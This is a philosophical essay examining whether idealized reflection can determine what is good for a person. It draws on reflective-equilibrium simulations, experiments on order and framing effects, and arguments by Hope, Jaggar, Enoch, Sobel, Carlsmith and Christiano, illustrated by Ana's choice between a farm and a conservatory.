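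He also looked for partial agreement. Two positions are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, the share of compatible positions rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise has little to do with agreement, because a starting position that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other, and reasoners remove such contradictions as they go. Compatible positions may also have little in common. For example, a version of Ana who has decided on the farm is compatible with one who has no opinion about it. Of the pairs that began as compatible, 17% ended up incompatible.

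More simulations gave compatible results when Freivogel put more weight on systematicity, a factor he thinks critics of the method underestimate. The amount of agreement therefore depends partly on a weight that someone has to choose. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) examines four variants of the model, so a theorist who built the model into a definition of value would also have to choose a variant.

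Finally, Freivogel considered whether people could justify anything by this method. He took 30 sets of arguments and, for each, ran the process from all 2,186 non-empty starting positions. For a typical set, 870 of these positions led to full equilibria, but only 22 of the equilibria were different. The process therefore excludes most positions. Yet for every sentence in every set, at least one equilibrium contained the sentence and another contained its negation. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several positions to be justified, but not all of them. This is acceptable in a theory of justification, since two people with different evidence can both be justified. It is harder to accept in a theory on which reaching an equilibrium makes a life good for someone.

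Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and are less optimistic. Every individual in their model is certain to reach equilibrium, but it is still "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Neither result refutes Michael Smith's expectation that fully rational people would come to share their desires. The sentences in Freivogel's model have no content, his reasoners never talk to each other, and he suggests that discovering a disagreement might lead them to revise further. But Smith can't assume that people will converge merely because each makes her own views more coherent.

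### Philosophers and the order of cases

People are sensitive to order even in much simpler tasks. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy reduces this sensitivity. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they recruited more than 300 philosophers and larger groups of other academics and of non-academics. Participants rated hypothetical actions on a seven-point scale from good to bad, and the experimenters varied the order of the actions.

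Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers and other groups to rate two actions. In one case, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the other, someone stops the trolley by pushing a person in front of it. Participants tended to rate the two actions more alike if they read about the pushing first, and this effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. Participants were then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The order in which philosophers had read the cases also influenced which principles they endorsed. Anyone seeking reflective equilibrium also has to move from judgments about cases to principles.

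Giving participants more time to reflect didn't reduce the effects of order, which suggests that the effects didn't arise just because people answered too quickly. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were as large in this group as in the others. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

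The 2015 experiments also tested the effect of wording, using a version of a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981 that 72% of participants chose the certain programme when its description mentioned lives saved, but only 22% did when it mentioned 400 deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found philosophers no less susceptible to such wording than other academics. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to remove the difficulty Velleman raised about how Ana pictures the conservatory's graduates.

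These experiments can't show how an ideal reasoner would behave. A short wait is much less than Ana's free month, let alone centuries of thought, and an ideal reasoner could return to the first case after reading the second. The experimenters compared groups who read the cases in different orders, so they didn't learn whether any one person would have reached a different view in the long run. But the results do count against one reason for optimism. If order had affected experts who thought hard less than everyone else, we could have expected it to affect still better reasoners even less. The experiments found no such trend.

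A fast enough reasoner could try every order. Ten considerations can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, too many for Ana but not for a computer. If every arrangement led to the farm, the order would not matter. But suppose two-thirds led to the farm and one-third to the conservatory. A tracking theorist could treat the results as imperfect measurements of a single fact and go with the majority. A constitutive theorist would need some other reason to let the most common result decide.

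### The novel that turns its readers into egoists

Reflection usually involves reading, talking and trying things, as well as rearranging one's commitments. These experiences can change what people care about without giving them any false beliefs. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. A theorist who wants to know what the man would value after ideal reflection has to decide whether that reflection includes reading the novel.

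Where there is an independent truth, we can often distinguish insight from what Carlsmith calls mind-hacking. If an orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, we know that he has misled her. For values, Carlsmith considers testing whether an influence would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could persuade his audience of anything is a poor guide to what matters, and so is a pattern of pixels that could do the same. But this test wrongly excludes Ana's love for her town and parents, since she would have loved different ones if she had grown up with them. It also fails to exclude the novel's influence, which depends on the novel's particular content. And we usually object to an influence that can produce any belief because it doesn't reliably lead people to the truth, but a constitutive theorist can't make that objection about values.

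It helps to ask how the novel changes people. It might make the man suspect that he has been generous mainly out of fear of disapproval. He can check this against his memory of his own behaviour, and if it is true, his change of heart looks like ordinary self-knowledge. Or the novel may sway him by making all the egoists charming and all the altruists dull, in which case he can remind himself of the dull egoists he has met. But it might instead give him a vivid sense of living for himself, and he might find that he wants to, which leaves him no claim to check.

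Letting the man decide beforehand whether the novel counts would protect his altruism. But if Ana could also have excluded anything that might change her mind at seventeen, she could hardly have learned anything from reflection. If the man decides afterwards, he will approve of the novel because he has read it. Letting him read everything eventually doesn't solve the problem either, because what comes first may determine what he makes of the rest. He might find the novel shallow after ten years of work in a hospice, but if he read it first, he might find the hospice merely depressing.

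### Hope's argument about practical reflection

Simon Hope, who defended O'Neill's distinction against Lawford-Smith, has a more general objection to idealized reasoning. In the paper where he defends it, Hope argues that we can't decide which idealizations are justified in moral philosophy until we know what form moral reflection should take. We can reconstruct his argument as follows:

1. Whether an idealization is justified depends on the form of the reflection in which someone uses it.
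2. Reflection on general standards of practical reason must itself be practical.
3. Standards of justice and morality are general standards of practical reason.
4. So reflection on standards of justice and morality must be practical.
5. Practical reflection can't support many of the idealizations that moral and political philosophers use.
6. So those idealizations are out of place in reflection on justice and morality.

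The Political Theory Research Group (2016) explains the distinction between theoretical and practical reason in a report on Hope's seminar. In theoretical reasoning, a person describes something that exists independently of her, as when she identifies the contents of a dish as butter. In practical reasoning, she asks what to do, and her reasoning brings about the thing she is reasoning about. Ana reasons theoretically when she works out whether the farm makes a profit, and practically when she decides whether to run it.

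The first premise is fairly modest. Ignoring friction may suit a physicist's purpose even if no similar falsehood suits someone who is deciding how to live. In a later paper, *Political Philosophy as Practical Philosophy*, Hope thinks someone should argue against the view that moral and political theories can use idealizations just as scientific theories do, and calls his 2016 paper "a first attempt".

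The third premise limits what the argument can show about extrapolated-preference accounts. It applies to Firth's observer and Smith's convergent reasoners, since Firth and Smith use them to explain moral claims. But a person's good is not obviously a standard of practical reason. We can ask what is good for a dog without deciding to do anything, and Railton could say that he asks the same sort of question about Lonnie.

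The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise. According to the Political Theory Research Group, Hope supports this premise with two claims about justice. People apply a standard of justice repeatedly throughout their lives, so they can't treat it as a plan for an ideal state of affairs that someone will set up once and for all. And because people have to act justly together, a philosopher must ask how the standard could come to be adopted by many different agents. This requires learning which moral concepts they already have and how they acquired them through their history and culture. She can't idealize these facts away, because they determine whether the standard could motivate anyone to act.

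It would not help to appeal to possibilities that only God or an ideal observer could grasp. Hope suspects in a note that this reply is meaningless, because "neither alternative is an alternative for us". But practical reasoning has room for some idealized versions of ourselves. When Ana asks what she would think after a good night's sleep, she is still trying to decide what to do. Hope can allow this idealization, since he rejects many but not all of them. His argument is stronger against a reasoner whose thoughts Ana could never follow, even with patient explanation.

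### Whether predicting a choice is deliberating

If Hope is right about the difference between theoretical and practical reasoning, working out what an ideal self would want may not be deliberation at all. Suppose Ana's cousin bets on what she will choose. He studies her diaries and past decisions, and correctly concludes that she will choose the farm. His reasoning is theoretical. If Ana studied the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, she would have predicted her choice without making it. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal resembles the cousin, and the people whose wishes it predicts needn't deliberate about anything.

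However, Ana can sensibly use forecasts of her own judgment. If a neighbour offers late at night to buy one of the fields, she might refuse at once because she expects that she would refuse in the morning. She assumes that once rested she would notice a problem that she is too tired to notice now, such as a low price or an odd clause in the contract. Her forecast is evidence of such a problem, even though she doesn't know what it is.

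A forecast about an ideal self can work in the same way if that self would know relevant facts that the actual person doesn't. But the ideal Ana might know no additional relevant facts, and only give more weight to her vocation and less to her promise. In that case, unless one way of weighing them is correct, the forecast doesn't show Ana anything she has missed. She would learn only that a certain process would make her choose the conservatory, and she would still have to decide whether to act on that result.

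Another of Hope's claims bears on advice from an ideal self. He thinks someone who fully knows what to do must also know why she should do it, though he admits this may be the most controversial claim in that part of his paper. The claim seems too strong for everyday advice. If a doctor tells Lonnie to drink clear fluids, Lonnie knows what to do before he hears anything about dehydration. Hope could answer that Lonnie does know why, since he has good reason to trust doctors about his health.

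His claim is more convincing about the choice between Ana's two lives. Suppose an improved self recommends the conservatory for reasons that Ana can't understand. She would have to live with the decision for decades and explain to her father why she had broken her promise. She could tell him that her ideal self had recommended the conservatory, but not what was good about it.

Moral realists, who hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone would want, can resist Hope's argument at an earlier point. The philosopher Sem de Maagt and an anonymous reviewer told Hope that he seemed to assume that some forms of realism are false. If there are independent moral facts, reflection on them could be theoretical, and Hope notes that many realists compare moral inquiry to science. A realist might describe an ideal observer for the same reason that an astronomer wants a better telescope. She could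 agree that Ana reasons practically when she decides what to do, but insist that Ana must first complete the different task of finding out what is right.

Hope replies that he doesn't assume realism is false. He hopes his argument offers a way to reject the forms of realism that make moral reflection theoretical. If his second and third premises are true, those forms may be mistaken. But he says showing this would take much more work, and a realist who rejects either premise has no reason yet to give up her ideal observer.

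A constitutive theorist can't use the realist's reply as it stands, but she can give a similar one. What Ana would want after a given process of reflection is a psychological fact, so finding it out is a theoretical task even if no value exists independently of Ana's wants. This justifies predicting the result of a process once the theorist has chosen one. It doesn't help the theorist choose, because each process gives her a different psychological fact to predict.

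### Imagined discussions and real ones

Hope thinks moral reflection has to concern what many people could adopt together. In *Ideal and Nonideal Reasoning in Educational Theory*, Jaggar (2015) argues that people also have to do much of the reasoning together. She sets four conditions on any method of justifying moral claims. The people involved must be able to follow the reasoning and act on its results, and the resulting principles must be morally acceptable and specific enough to guide them. She then criticizes several idealized methods, including ideal observers and Rawls's imagined choosers.

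Her main complaint is that these methods replace discussion with a monologue. Rawls's choosers seem to negotiate, but they have the same motives and reason in the same way, so one of them could choose the principles alone. Jaggar calls such figures "philosophers' puppets". A philosopher who imagines how Ana's father would argue can give him only arguments the philosopher has thought of. In a real discussion, Ana's father might say something neither the philosopher nor Ana expected.

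An accurate simulation would partly escape this complaint. If an AI could predict Ana's father well enough, the predicted father would raise the unexpected objection too. But Jaggar also thinks that justifying a claim is something people do with one another, and that they succeed only if others recognize their reasons as good. A correct prediction that Ana's father would accept some policy after years of discussion doesn't give him a reason he can recognize now. This is a serious objection to imposing the policy on him, but a weaker one to a theory of Ana's own good, since a life might be good for her even if nobody could convince her father of it.

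In real discussions, people with more power may stop others from speaking. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas therefore holds that moral claims are justified only if people could agree on them in a discussion free of repression and inequality. Jaggar objects that he offers no practical way to approximate such a discussion. She and Theresa Tobin also argue that his supposedly neutral rules favour modern Western ways of reasoning. They would begin with case studies of real disputes, especially between people of unequal power, and look for practices of reasoning that succeeded. They expect different practices to suit different situations, so they don't look for one ideal form of deliberation.

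They still need to say what counts as success. Jaggar's fourth condition is part of the answer, since it rules out practices that lead people to accept injustice. But a constitutive theorist can't apply that test to the practice that is supposed to determine what is valuable. She could use Jaggar's other conditions and require that Ana be able to follow the reasoning and act on its result. These conditions still allow many forms of deliberation, including both of the rules that gave Ana different lives.

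Jaggar accepts some uses of idealized methods. She thinks invented cases can sharpen people's thinking, and that imagining yourself in someone else's position can be useful if you remember how easily you may get it wrong. Ana could prepare for a conversation with her father by imagining his replies. But if he then told her that he had never wanted her to keep the promise, she would learn something she might never have learned through her own reflection.

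## What could make one idealized process the right one

A constitutive theorist can describe many processes of reflection, some of which lead Ana to want the farm and others the conservatory. The theorist has to explain why the wants from one process determine what is good for Ana when the wants from another do not. David Enoch, who compared idealization to repairing a watch, doubts that the theorist has a good reason to idealize at all.

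### Enoch's challenge

We can set out the argument of Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* as follows:

1. The natural reason to idealize someone's responses is that better responses are a more reliable guide to a fact that doesn't depend on them.
2. On a constitutive view, what is good for Ana depends on her idealized responses, so there is no independent fact for them to track.
3. So a constitutive theorist needs some other reason to idealize.
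4. None of the other reasons in the literature is good enough, unless the theorist is willing to revise the ordinary idea of value.
5. So a constitutive theorist who won't revise that idea has no good reason to idealize.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Enoch supports it by going through the reasons he has found, so a defender can answer him by producing a new one. Sobel reports that one reason Enoch rejects is that idealized desires give the right verdicts about cases like the bottle of petrol. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says that a great many theories could match our verdicts, so a theorist needs further support for hers. He also rejects Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice, because he thinks that practice reflects a belief in independent values.

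The exception for revising the idea of value is a large one because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their accounts as revisions. These philosophers can admit that people ordinarily believe in independent values, and propose a replacement that keeps as much of ordinary practice as possible. That aim would justify improving Ana's conditions and asking her to use her imagination, since people already do both when they face a hard choice. It gives much less support to superhuman powers or an exact weighing rule, which are not part of anyone's practice.

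Enoch also thinks constitutive theorists face a dilemma. They want Ana's good to be connected with Ana as she is, which is a reason to rely on her actual desires. But a theory based on her actual desires would too often be wrong about what is good for her. Idealizing her desires gives better results, and Enoch suspects theorists do it only to avoid the wrong ones.

### Wanting the thing as it really is

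Sobel offers a reason for idealizing that he thinks Enoch missed. He describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She does want to marry him, but in a sense she wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Sobel holds that if a person's good depends on what she wants, the desires that count should be desires for the thing as it really is. To find those, we have to ask what she would want if she understood it accurately.

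Sobel accepts that idealization helps people track facts, but the facts he has in mind are about what the options would be like. The woman can be wrong about how she and her husband would spend their evenings, even if there is no independent fact about how good those evenings would be. Sobel also doubts that theorists chose full information to get the verdicts they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, so requiring full information would be a poor way to secure particular verdicts.

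Sobel's reason justifies improving Ana's capacities as well as her conditions. If she can't picture life on the farm accurately from accounts and photographs of it, she needs a better imagination, and perhaps a better memory to keep both lives in mind. But Sobel's reason doesn't justify every such improvement. The improved Ana has to understand what the farm would be like for the actual Ana, and she might misjudge that if she found every human conversation unbearably slow and couldn't set that reaction aside.

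This defence mostly does not extend to how a person deliberates. The woman with circular preferences among desserts knows exactly what ice cream, pie and cake are like, so she desires them as they really are, yet her desires still conflict. Likewise, Sobel has given no reason to change how Ana weighs a promise against a vocation once she understands both of her possible lives.

Sobel mentions another defence that might also justify idealizing the process. On this defence, the function of reason is to discover what is true, so someone who forms her desires in the light of the facts is more rational, and giving authority to the desires she would have if she were more rational hardly seems ad hoc. If being rational includes being consistent and weighing things correctly, the defence would cover the process too, but the theorist would then need an account of correct weighing. Sobel notes that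 Lillehammer, another critic, objects that the defence relies on normative notions subjectivists were hoping to explain, and Sobel himself sets the defence aside.

He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thinks only actual desires can keep a person's good from being alien to her. But visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to feel threatened by the desires she would form on hearing the answer. People are also alienated from some of their actual desires, such as a smoker's craving for cigarettes.

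Enoch replies to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He starts by observing that philosophers who explain values by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. He had already challenged Donald Hubin on this point. Hubin doesn't need imaginary desires because he counts only the things people actually want for their own sake, but Enoch asked him why those desires should count and others not.

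The same question applies to Sobel, who says that desires for things as they really are form "a natural class". But so do the desires a person has had since childhood. His best answer is that a theory about wanting X should prefer the desires that are more truly for X. That seems a good answer for information, but it doesn't help someone who has to privilege the desires that result from comparing totals over those that result from comparing pairs, since both sets may be equally accurate about their objects.

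### Colours, and the roles of idealization

In *Normative reasons*, Jurjako answers Enoch by comparing reasons for action with colours. If a lemon's colour depends on how it looks to normal people in daylight, someone who sees it under a red lamp can still be wrong about its colour, and can correct the mistake by carrying it to a window. Jurjako argues that an account of reasons can answer Enoch if it can distinguish appearance from reality in this way.

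He also denies that ordinary talk about reasons commits us to values that exist independently of us. He thinks it commits us only to the possibility of getting our reasons wrong, which a response-based account can allow. If he is right, Enoch can't assume that people who try to improve their judgments must believe in such values.

The comparison with colour supports idealizing conditions, since daylight is a condition. It supports idealizing capacities only up to the normal human level. Bees can see ultraviolet markings on some flowers that look plain yellow to us, but we don't conclude that we are wrong to call those flowers plain yellow. The comparison offers little guidance on the form of deliberation, because people don't have to weigh anything to see that a lemon is yellow.

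It also doesn't show which standard to adopt. If people had always lived by candlelight, they might have made it the standard for judging color and classified a few things differently, which would hardly have mattered. But in Ana's case, a different standard could mean that she moves to another country for the rest of her life.

Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealization overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He holds that subjectivism requires us to idealize a person's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. They usually ask what someone would want with full information or full experience.

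The distinction between roles matters here because different improvements may need different defences. Telling Ana about the conservatory gives her a more accurate picture of something she wants. Making preferences consistent has another purpose. A theorist might say that the woman with the circular preferences needs some consistency before she has an attitude that could determine which dessert is best for her. That would justify idealizing part of the process, but it wouldn't settle which of her three preferences to drop. Dorsey's distinction clarifies what a theorist has to defend, but doesn't by itself justify idealizing either the conditions or the process.

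### Why we can't just check that her values survive

To allow any process that leaves Ana's values unchanged, a theorist would need a way to identify those values without idealization. Carlsmith explains the difficulty by imagining Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written its goal, to maximize paperclips, in a particular place in its code. Engineers could make Clippy as clever and well informed as they liked, then check the code to make sure the goal was still there. But since they could learn what Clippy values by reading the code, they wouldn't need idealization to find out.

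Ana has no such place in her brain. Her beliefs, habits, loyalties and wants are entangled, and some of them conflict. A constitutive theorist idealizes her to get from this tangle to something as definite as Clippy's goal, so the theorist can't first identify Ana's true values and then choose a process that preserves them. Carlsmith considers three other ways to tell a good process from a blow on the head, which could also change what Ana wants.

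### A process that is right for everyone

The theorist might look for a process she can justify without appealing to anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks full information is the most promising candidate, and considers two defences of it.

One answer is that information prevents mistakes about means, as it does for the man with the bottle of petrol. But theorists usually also want idealization to resolve conflicts among people's ends. Ana, for example, knows how to pursue each of her ends but has too many of them.

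The other defence is that someone with full information has nothing left to learn, so she no longer has any reason to put off deciding until she knows more. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this but sees two difficulties. First, some people have little interest in the truth and would keep their comfortable illusions for ever if they could. A theorist who supplies the facts anyway would be applying a standard that these people reject. Second, information may not resolve anyone's conflicts. Constitutive theorists usually accept David Hume's view that people can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, so Ana can't work it out by learning the rest of the facts.

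So the theorist has to add rules for resolving conflicts, which are hard to justify without relying on values. Carlsmith considers borrowing standards that work in subjects that have right answers. For example, if simple theories in physics are more often true, perhaps a reflective person should prefer simple principles in ethics too. This would be a reason to give systematicity a high weight in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. But if simplicity is a virtue in physics because it leads to the truth, a constitutive theorist can't assume it is a virtue where there is no independent truth to find.

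She has similar trouble with traits such as empathy, calm and freedom from bias. For example, we usually call a tendency a bias because it leads people away from the truth. If Ana gives her family's wishes more weight than a stranger would, we can't call this a bias unless we have some idea of how much weight those wishes should have.

This still allows some improvements. The step that restores a commitment Ana gave up for nothing seems acceptable whatever she values. But such uncontroversial improvements don't settle most of the process, including which of her two weighing rules to use.

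### A process that the person favours

If facts about the world don't determine which process is right, perhaps Ana can choose it. Suppose she trusts the conclusions she reaches on long walks alone. The theorist could then give her as many walks as she needs, without having to decide whether solitude is better than company. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does something similar when it extrapolates people in the way they wish to be extrapolated.

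But Ana may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about where to live. After a quarrel with her father she trusts her thinking more when she is alone, and after a good evening with her cousin she thinks people reason better together. If the theorist tells her to resolve this by whichever method she favours, she is no better off than a committee that can't agree on a voting rule and is told to vote on it.

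Some theorists seem to hope that people already have a plan for working out their values, so that we only need to predict the result. Carlsmith doubts that most people's habits of thought amount to such a plan. A person might choose one way of reflecting on a sunny day and another on a rainy one, or choose differently after reading the same books in a different order. If we asked them which choice best represented their plan, their answer might also depend on the weather.

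The proposal also lets people's views about their desires override those desires, as Yudkowsky does when he lets Fred's wish not to hate prevail over his hatred. But suppose a snobbish teacher has made Ana ashamed of caring about the farm, so that she wishes she didn't. If her wish always prevails, it removes something she may love, and the theorist hasn't explained why the wish has more authority than the love when both are among her actual attitudes.

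Finally, people can be wrong about how to reflect. At seventeen, Ana might have approved of deciding quickly and never reconsidering. Carlsmith points out that some people's favoured methods would fix their beliefs early and leave them permanently deceived. If a person's actual attitudes determine the right process, these people make no mistake in choosing those methods. But people often judge a method by its results. If Ana's solitary walks led her to stop caring about everyone she knew, she might reasonably conclude that she should have walked less.

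### A process that she would favour after reflection

If a theorist says that the young Ana would have chosen a better method after more thought, the theorist also has to say what that thought involves. If the right process is the one Ana would choose after going through the right process, we need to know which process is right before we can find out which one she would choose.

To avoid the circle, a theorist might require that Ana would endorse the process after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is too easy to meet. If someone brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful, since otherwise she would never have devoted her life to making them. More ordinary processes can meet the requirement too. Years of solitary reflection might make her value independence and so endorse solitude, while years of discussion might make her value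 other people's opinions and so endorse discussion.

We can state the requirement in symbols. Let V(*p*) be the set of processes Ana would approve of after going through process *p*. A process approves itself if

> *p* ∈ V(*p*).

This test does exclude some processes. Ana might come home from the camp where everyone praised farming and realize that the people there had manipulated her. But brainwashing, solitude and discussion all pass. A theorist could demand instead that Ana approve of *p* whichever process she went through, so that *p* belongs to V(*q*) for every process *q*. Then solitude fails, because she would reject it after years of discussion, and discussion fails for the corresponding reason. Perhaps nothing would pass. A reasonable test would have to count Ana's approval after only some processes. To choose them, the theorist would already have to know which processes were good.

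### Checking the checkers

A theorist might try to avoid both difficulties by starting with a process that seems good and adding safeguards. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may not take any reasoning step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years.

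A theorist who specifies how many copies of a person should reflect, and for how long, might wonder why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. A second group could check the original group's reasoning, but it might also make mistakes, so perhaps a third group should check each of its steps. Suppose every group's reasoning has 100 steps, and a separate group checks each one. The original group takes 100 steps, the groups that check them take 10,000 in total, and the groups that check *those* take a million. At level *n* there are 100ⁿ steps. Wherever the theorist stops, the reasoning at the last level is unchecked.

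Nobody has to carry out all this checking, so its length doesn't matter. A tracking theorist can also accept some uncertainty. She can admit that her last group might be wrong, and stop when another level would be unlikely to make the answer more accurate. But on a constitutive view, the process is supposed to make its result correct. If ten copies of Ana would choose the farm and a hundred would choose the conservatory, "what ten copies would choose" and "what a hundred copies would choose" are two definitions of her good, so the theorist can't prefer the larger group on the ground that it is more often right.

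### Small steps, each approved by the last

In response to Carlsmith, Christiano accepts that an idealized self doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thinks it is a useful guide. He suggests improving a person a little at a time, with each version of the person approving the next change. The early steps might remove obvious obstacles, such as the danger of extinction or a destructive conflict that leaves people no time to think. The improved person could then decide how to continue, probably better than we would.

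This is a stronger test than self-approval, because the person has to approve each change before it happens. The man who feared the novel that would make him an egoist could refuse to read it, even if he would have been grateful afterwards. Ana could likewise refuse the brainwashing. If her first step is a week of good sleep, she can understand the change and has good reason to expect it to improve her judgment.

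Requiring Ana to approve each step still doesn't select a single process. She might be equally willing to spend a month with her father first or a month with the musicians first, and the choice might affect what she agreed to next. If she had only two acceptable options at each of ten steps, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes. Some might end in the same place, but her approval of each step doesn't guarantee it. Errors also still build up over a long series of small changes, since Ana as she was at the start never gets to approve the person she is at the end.

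Christiano recognizes much of this. He thinks the method soon stops being useful, once people have dealt with their most urgent and obvious problems, and leaves them with hard questions about which further changes are best. He also thinks that even the simplest steps involve values, because they can alter the balance between a person's conflicting desires. A month of rest might strengthen Ana's wish for a quiet life and weaken her ambition. That may be an acceptable risk for someone who wants better advice, but a constitutive theorist would have to say that the new balance was the correct one.

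### Hoping that the processes agree

If every reasonable process led Ana to the same life, the theorist wouldn't have to choose one. Carlsmith allows that this might happen. Adding more copies, years and levels of checking might eventually stop changing the result, and people who start with different methods might end up with similar values.

There is little evidence that different idealized processes would agree. Even simulated reasoners using the same method usually reached different equilibria when they started in different places. The theorist also has to decide which processes must agree. They won't if she includes brainwashing, but if she excludes every process that gives an unusual result, agreement among the rest will show nothing. She needs a way to identify reasonable processes that doesn't depend on their results.

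Agreement could also have a bad cause. Carlsmith imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his ideal selves would then share the same values, but we might suspect that the idea had corrupted them. A tracking theorist can explain the suspicion by saying that the idea leads people away from what is really valuable. It is less clear what a constitutive theorist can say, since every process she was willing to trust leads to the same result. Carlsmith adds that followers of Hume may doubt that this could happen, because they think fully informed minds could value almost anything.

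### Accepting that some questions have no answer

A theorist can also accept that the processes disagree and rely on the conclusions they share. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If nearly all of them reject such a life, choosing it would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting rule can still agree to reject one that would be terrible for everyone.

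The strictest version of this reply counts one life as better for Ana than another only if every acceptable process ranks it higher. For a set P of acceptable processes, this means that

> X is better for A than Y if and only if A would prefer X to Y after every process *p* in P.

Suppose P contains only the two weighing rules that lead Ana to different lives. Both rules rank the conservatory and the farm above a life of eating bricks, so both lives are better for her than that one. But one rule ranks the conservatory first and the other ranks the farm first, so there is no fact about which of the two is better for her. As long as each process ranks the options consistently, this definition never produces a circular ranking, because if every process ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every process also ranks X above Z.

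Unanimity becomes harder to achieve as P grows, and a theorist might prefer to go by what most of the processes recommend. But then circles can return. Suppose three processes rank Ana's possible lives in these ways:

| Process | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary reflection | Conservatory | Farm | Teaching |
| Discussion with her family | Farm | Teaching | Conservatory |
| A year of trying things out | Teaching | Conservatory | Farm |

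Two of the three prefer the conservatory to the farm, two prefer the farm to teaching, and two prefer teaching to the conservatory. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help either, because each life gets three points.

A theorist can reasonably tolerate some indeterminacy, and she doesn't need an exact list of acceptable processes to say that eating bricks would be bad for Ana. But a theorist who tolerates it must give up the claim that ideal reflection determines what is good for a person in general. Ideal reflection would often rule out terrible lives but fail to settle a choice between two decent ones.

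### Letting the actual person choose

Suppose reflection could turn Ana into several ideal selves, all fully informed and free from errors of reasoning, who recommend different lives. Someone who wants an answer in such cases might let Ana decide. No further ideal self can judge between them without raising the question of why that self's judgment should count, but Ana has a perspective of her own. Her chosen ideal self is the one she would pick if she were aware of them all, and on this view she should do what that self would want her to do.

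The arrangement is like trusteeship, in which a trustee acts on her own understanding of someone's interests rather than simply carrying out their wishes. Ana would choose which ideal self to trust in this way, so she would have a wise adviser and still have some control over her life. People already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they wouldn't like the person they would have to become to succeed in it.

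A choice Ana makes herself keeps her good more closely connected with what can motivate her than a vote among her ideal selves would, though a vote might seem fairer. A complicated count could leave her with a recommendation she has no wish to follow, especially if the winning voters had incompatible reasons for it.

The view also doesn't require Ana to choose the ideal self who resembles her most. That rule would be hard to apply, since we could measure resemblance by the number of commitments she keeps, by their strength, or by how long she has had them. It would also give special authority to her present desires, even though we idealized her because of their faults. She might look over her possible selves and find that a life she had never considered was what she wanted all along.

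One worry is that this again lets an ignorant and inconsistent person decide. The reply is that we can leave the choice to Ana because idealization has already removed the uninformed and confused options, and she can't go badly wrong among those that remain.

The reply is reasonable, but the imagined choice is itself an idealization. Nobody could be aware of all their possible ideal selves, and Ana's choice might depend on how the theorist presented hers. She might pick the musician if she met her first, or the farmer if she heard the farmer describe what happened to her parents. If so, the theorist needs to specify the right way to present the selves. The view also requires Ana to have a definite response. If she is as torn between the musician and the farmer as she is between the two lives, there may be no fact about which self she would choose.

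### Whether to defer at all

Carlsmith draws the more radical conclusion that deferring to an ideal self is partly a choice, and that no fact about what a person would want under other conditions can settle that choice.

Carlsmith supports this with an odd feature of some extrapolated-preference accounts. Suppose that, according to one such theory, Ana should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and she then gets full information. The theory now implies that she should do whatever she would do in her current situation. But she is still trying to find out what she should do, so this doesn't help her, and at some point she has to decide. Carlsmith notes that theories based on desires can avoid this circle, since people can discover that they want something without deciding to want it. He still thinks the example shows that reflection can't consist only in trying to match a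 standard. He calls that approach passive, using a contrast from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and recommends a more active one in which people partly create their values by choosing.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self's values, even if every process the friend had considered ideal would produce them. On this view, what the friend would become is one more fact for him to consider.

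Carlsmith still finds imaginary advisers useful. He sometimes pictures a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. If it began to alter its own mind and build whole civilizations of other ghosts, he would at first admire what they were doing, but would become less sure about deferring to them as they grew harder to understand. Similarly, we found it easier to accept improvements in Ana's conditions than large changes in her capacities.

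A defender of extrapolated-preference accounts can object that this makes it too easy to escape criticism. The man with the bottle of petrol can't make drinking it a good idea by declining to defer to his better-informed self. Carlsmith can agree, since the man is mistaken only about means. But the objection is stronger when it concerns someone's ends. Suppose Ana gives up music after one humiliating concert and says that she has chosen to be a farmer. We may want to say that she is making a mistake and would recognize it after a month's rest, but it is hard to see what the mistake could be if her choice creates the standard by which we judge it.

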